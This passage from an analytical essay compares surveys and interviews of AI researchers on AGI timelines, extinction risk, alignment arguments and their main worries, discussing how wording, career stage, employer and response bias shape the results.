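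The forecast date also depends heavily on how the question is asked. When AI Impacts asked other respondents when machines could do every occupation, the latest answer was 2098, 56 years later. An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply should be able to do every occupation. The survey's analysts could not fully explain the gap.

### Does belief in AGI come first?

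Between 2016 and 2022, the share of respondents calling the problem in Russell's argument very important or more rose by 19 points, while the expected date of AGI moved two years earlier. By 2023, the date had moved another 12 years earlier, but the share had fallen by four points. This is the opposite of the pattern we would expect if belief in AGI mattered most, though Gates's team described that belief as almost a prerequisite for accepting the arguments. The 2023 sample came from more conferences than the earlier ones, which may hide some of the effect.

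Individual answers fit the interviews better. Field's respondents who thought AGI was too far away to worry about were more likely to call the risks overstated (a correlation of 0.33) and less likely to expect AI to have self-preservation drives (−0.29). These correlations are about as strong as the links Gates's team found.

A much larger survey gives a similar result. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) found that 51% of researchers thought AGI inevitable and 24% did not. When asked what worried them most, only 5% of those who thought it inevitable mentioned existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who did not. Those who thought AGI inevitable were also much more likely to want AI developed as quickly as possible. Expecting AGI seems to make people care more about the subject, and some of them respond with enthusiasm.

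Fewer researchers may now rule out AGI. The technology news site Cybernews polled 103 of them in early October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 3.9% thought AGI was impossible and 22.3% thought it already existed, defined as matching a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. Among Gates's interviewees, 21 of 97 said only that AGI would never come. Gates's definition was harder to meet, and a media poll this small could easily be off by ten points. Most Cybernews respondents still saw the main dangers in how people would use AI, so accepting that AGI is possible evidently doesn't remove doubts about misalignment.

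### Career stage and employer

AI Impacts ran its 2022 survey, which covered career stage and employer, only months after Gates's interviews. *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* found that researchers with five years' experience or less saw greater risks from human-level AI than more senior researchers did. This fits Hobbhahn's impression that professors were the most dismissive, but conflicts with Gates's conclusion that top researchers were more sympathetic. A senior researcher isn't necessarily a top one, but Gates's evidence on citations was weak, so the survey is more trustworthy on this point.

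The results on employers are confusing. Academics were significantly more likely than industry researchers to see a serious chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad, but industry researchers were significantly more likely to see a serious chance of the same outcome caused by "human inability to control" AI. Loss of control is one way AI could cause extinction, so someone who puts 10% on extinction by that route should put at least 10% on the broader outcome. The median answers across all respondents didn't fit this rule either, at 5% for the broad question and 10% for the narrow one.

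Describing how a catastrophe might happen apparently makes it seem more likely. If the wording can double the median answer, differences between academics and industry researchers are hard to interpret. In the interviews, academics accepted both arguments only slightly more often, and employer may well matter little. O'Donovan and colleagues, however, found company researchers more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI. None of these surveys reaches many people at the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples, so they can't test the divide that Field, Douglas and Krueger heard about in their interviews.

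### Present harms and future risks

O'Donovan and colleagues, at University College London, wanted to know what researchers worry about without steering them towards forecasts. In June and July 2024 they emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 responses. One question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They sorted 3,718 written answers into categories, assigning up to three to each answer.

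| Main worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effect on jobs | 7.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |

Only 3% named existential risk, but that category is narrow. Adding the answers about alignment and control, advanced AI, human disempowerment and unspecified safety fears brings the total to at most 12%. Misuse and existing harms still clearly come first, as misuse did for many of Gates's interviewees.

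This result is compatible with the AI Impacts survey of December 2024, in which 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. A researcher can believe that and still worry most about something that is certain to happen this year. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise AI Impacts for treating researchers as if they could foresee the future, and for asking about extinction directly. Their own question has the opposite weakness, because it asks for only one worry and so cannot distinguish a person whose second greatest fear is extinction from one who thinks the idea absurd.

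The two surveys rank the concerns in the same order. When AI Impacts gave respondents a list of scenarios, 83% said the spread of false information was a cause for substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Dangerous groups getting powerful tools, authoritarian control and rising inequality came next, at around 70%. AI with badly set goals was well below these, at 46%. So researchers most readily accept present-day failures as a reason for concern, but nothing in either survey suggests that this leads them to accept the arguments about advanced AI.

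### What a survey gains and loses

Larger samples mainly improve precision. For a share of about 50%, the margin of error is ten points with Gates's 95 answers, 2.5 points with 1,580, and 1.5 points with 4,260. Surveys can also repeat a question in the same words for years, and respondents filling in a form have no friendly interviewer to please.

A larger sample doesn't correct for bias in who responds. Only 10% of the people AI Impacts invited in 2024 responded. If 51% of respondents put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more, but only 30% of nonrespondents would have, the share among everyone invited would be about 32%. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected this bias, because researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. AI Impacts found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates in 2023, but unworried people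 could still be missing from every group.

Unlike an interview, a survey gives no chance to ask respondents what they meant. The computational neuroscientist and Gates accepted the misspecified-objective argument for different reasons, but on a form both would tick "very important". If a researcher gave 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, an interviewer could point out the tension and find out which date the researcher believed. O'Donovan and colleagues left AGI undefined, so the 51% who thought it inevitable may have had very different systems in mind.

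The large surveys also do not show what would change respondents' minds. AI Impacts presents Russell's argument and records what respondents think of it, but does not reply to those who object or raise objections with those who agree.

In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing how the group responded. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a three-round study of 272 experts, run in late 2025. They expected the most severe harms of the next five years to come from dangerous AI capabilities, competition between developers, weapons and cyberattacks, concentrated power and false information. False information ranks beside the dangers of more capable systems in this study, but far above them in the larger surveys. The experts may have influenced each other, but they were also estimating how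 severe the harms would be, while O'Donovan's respondents named what worried them most.
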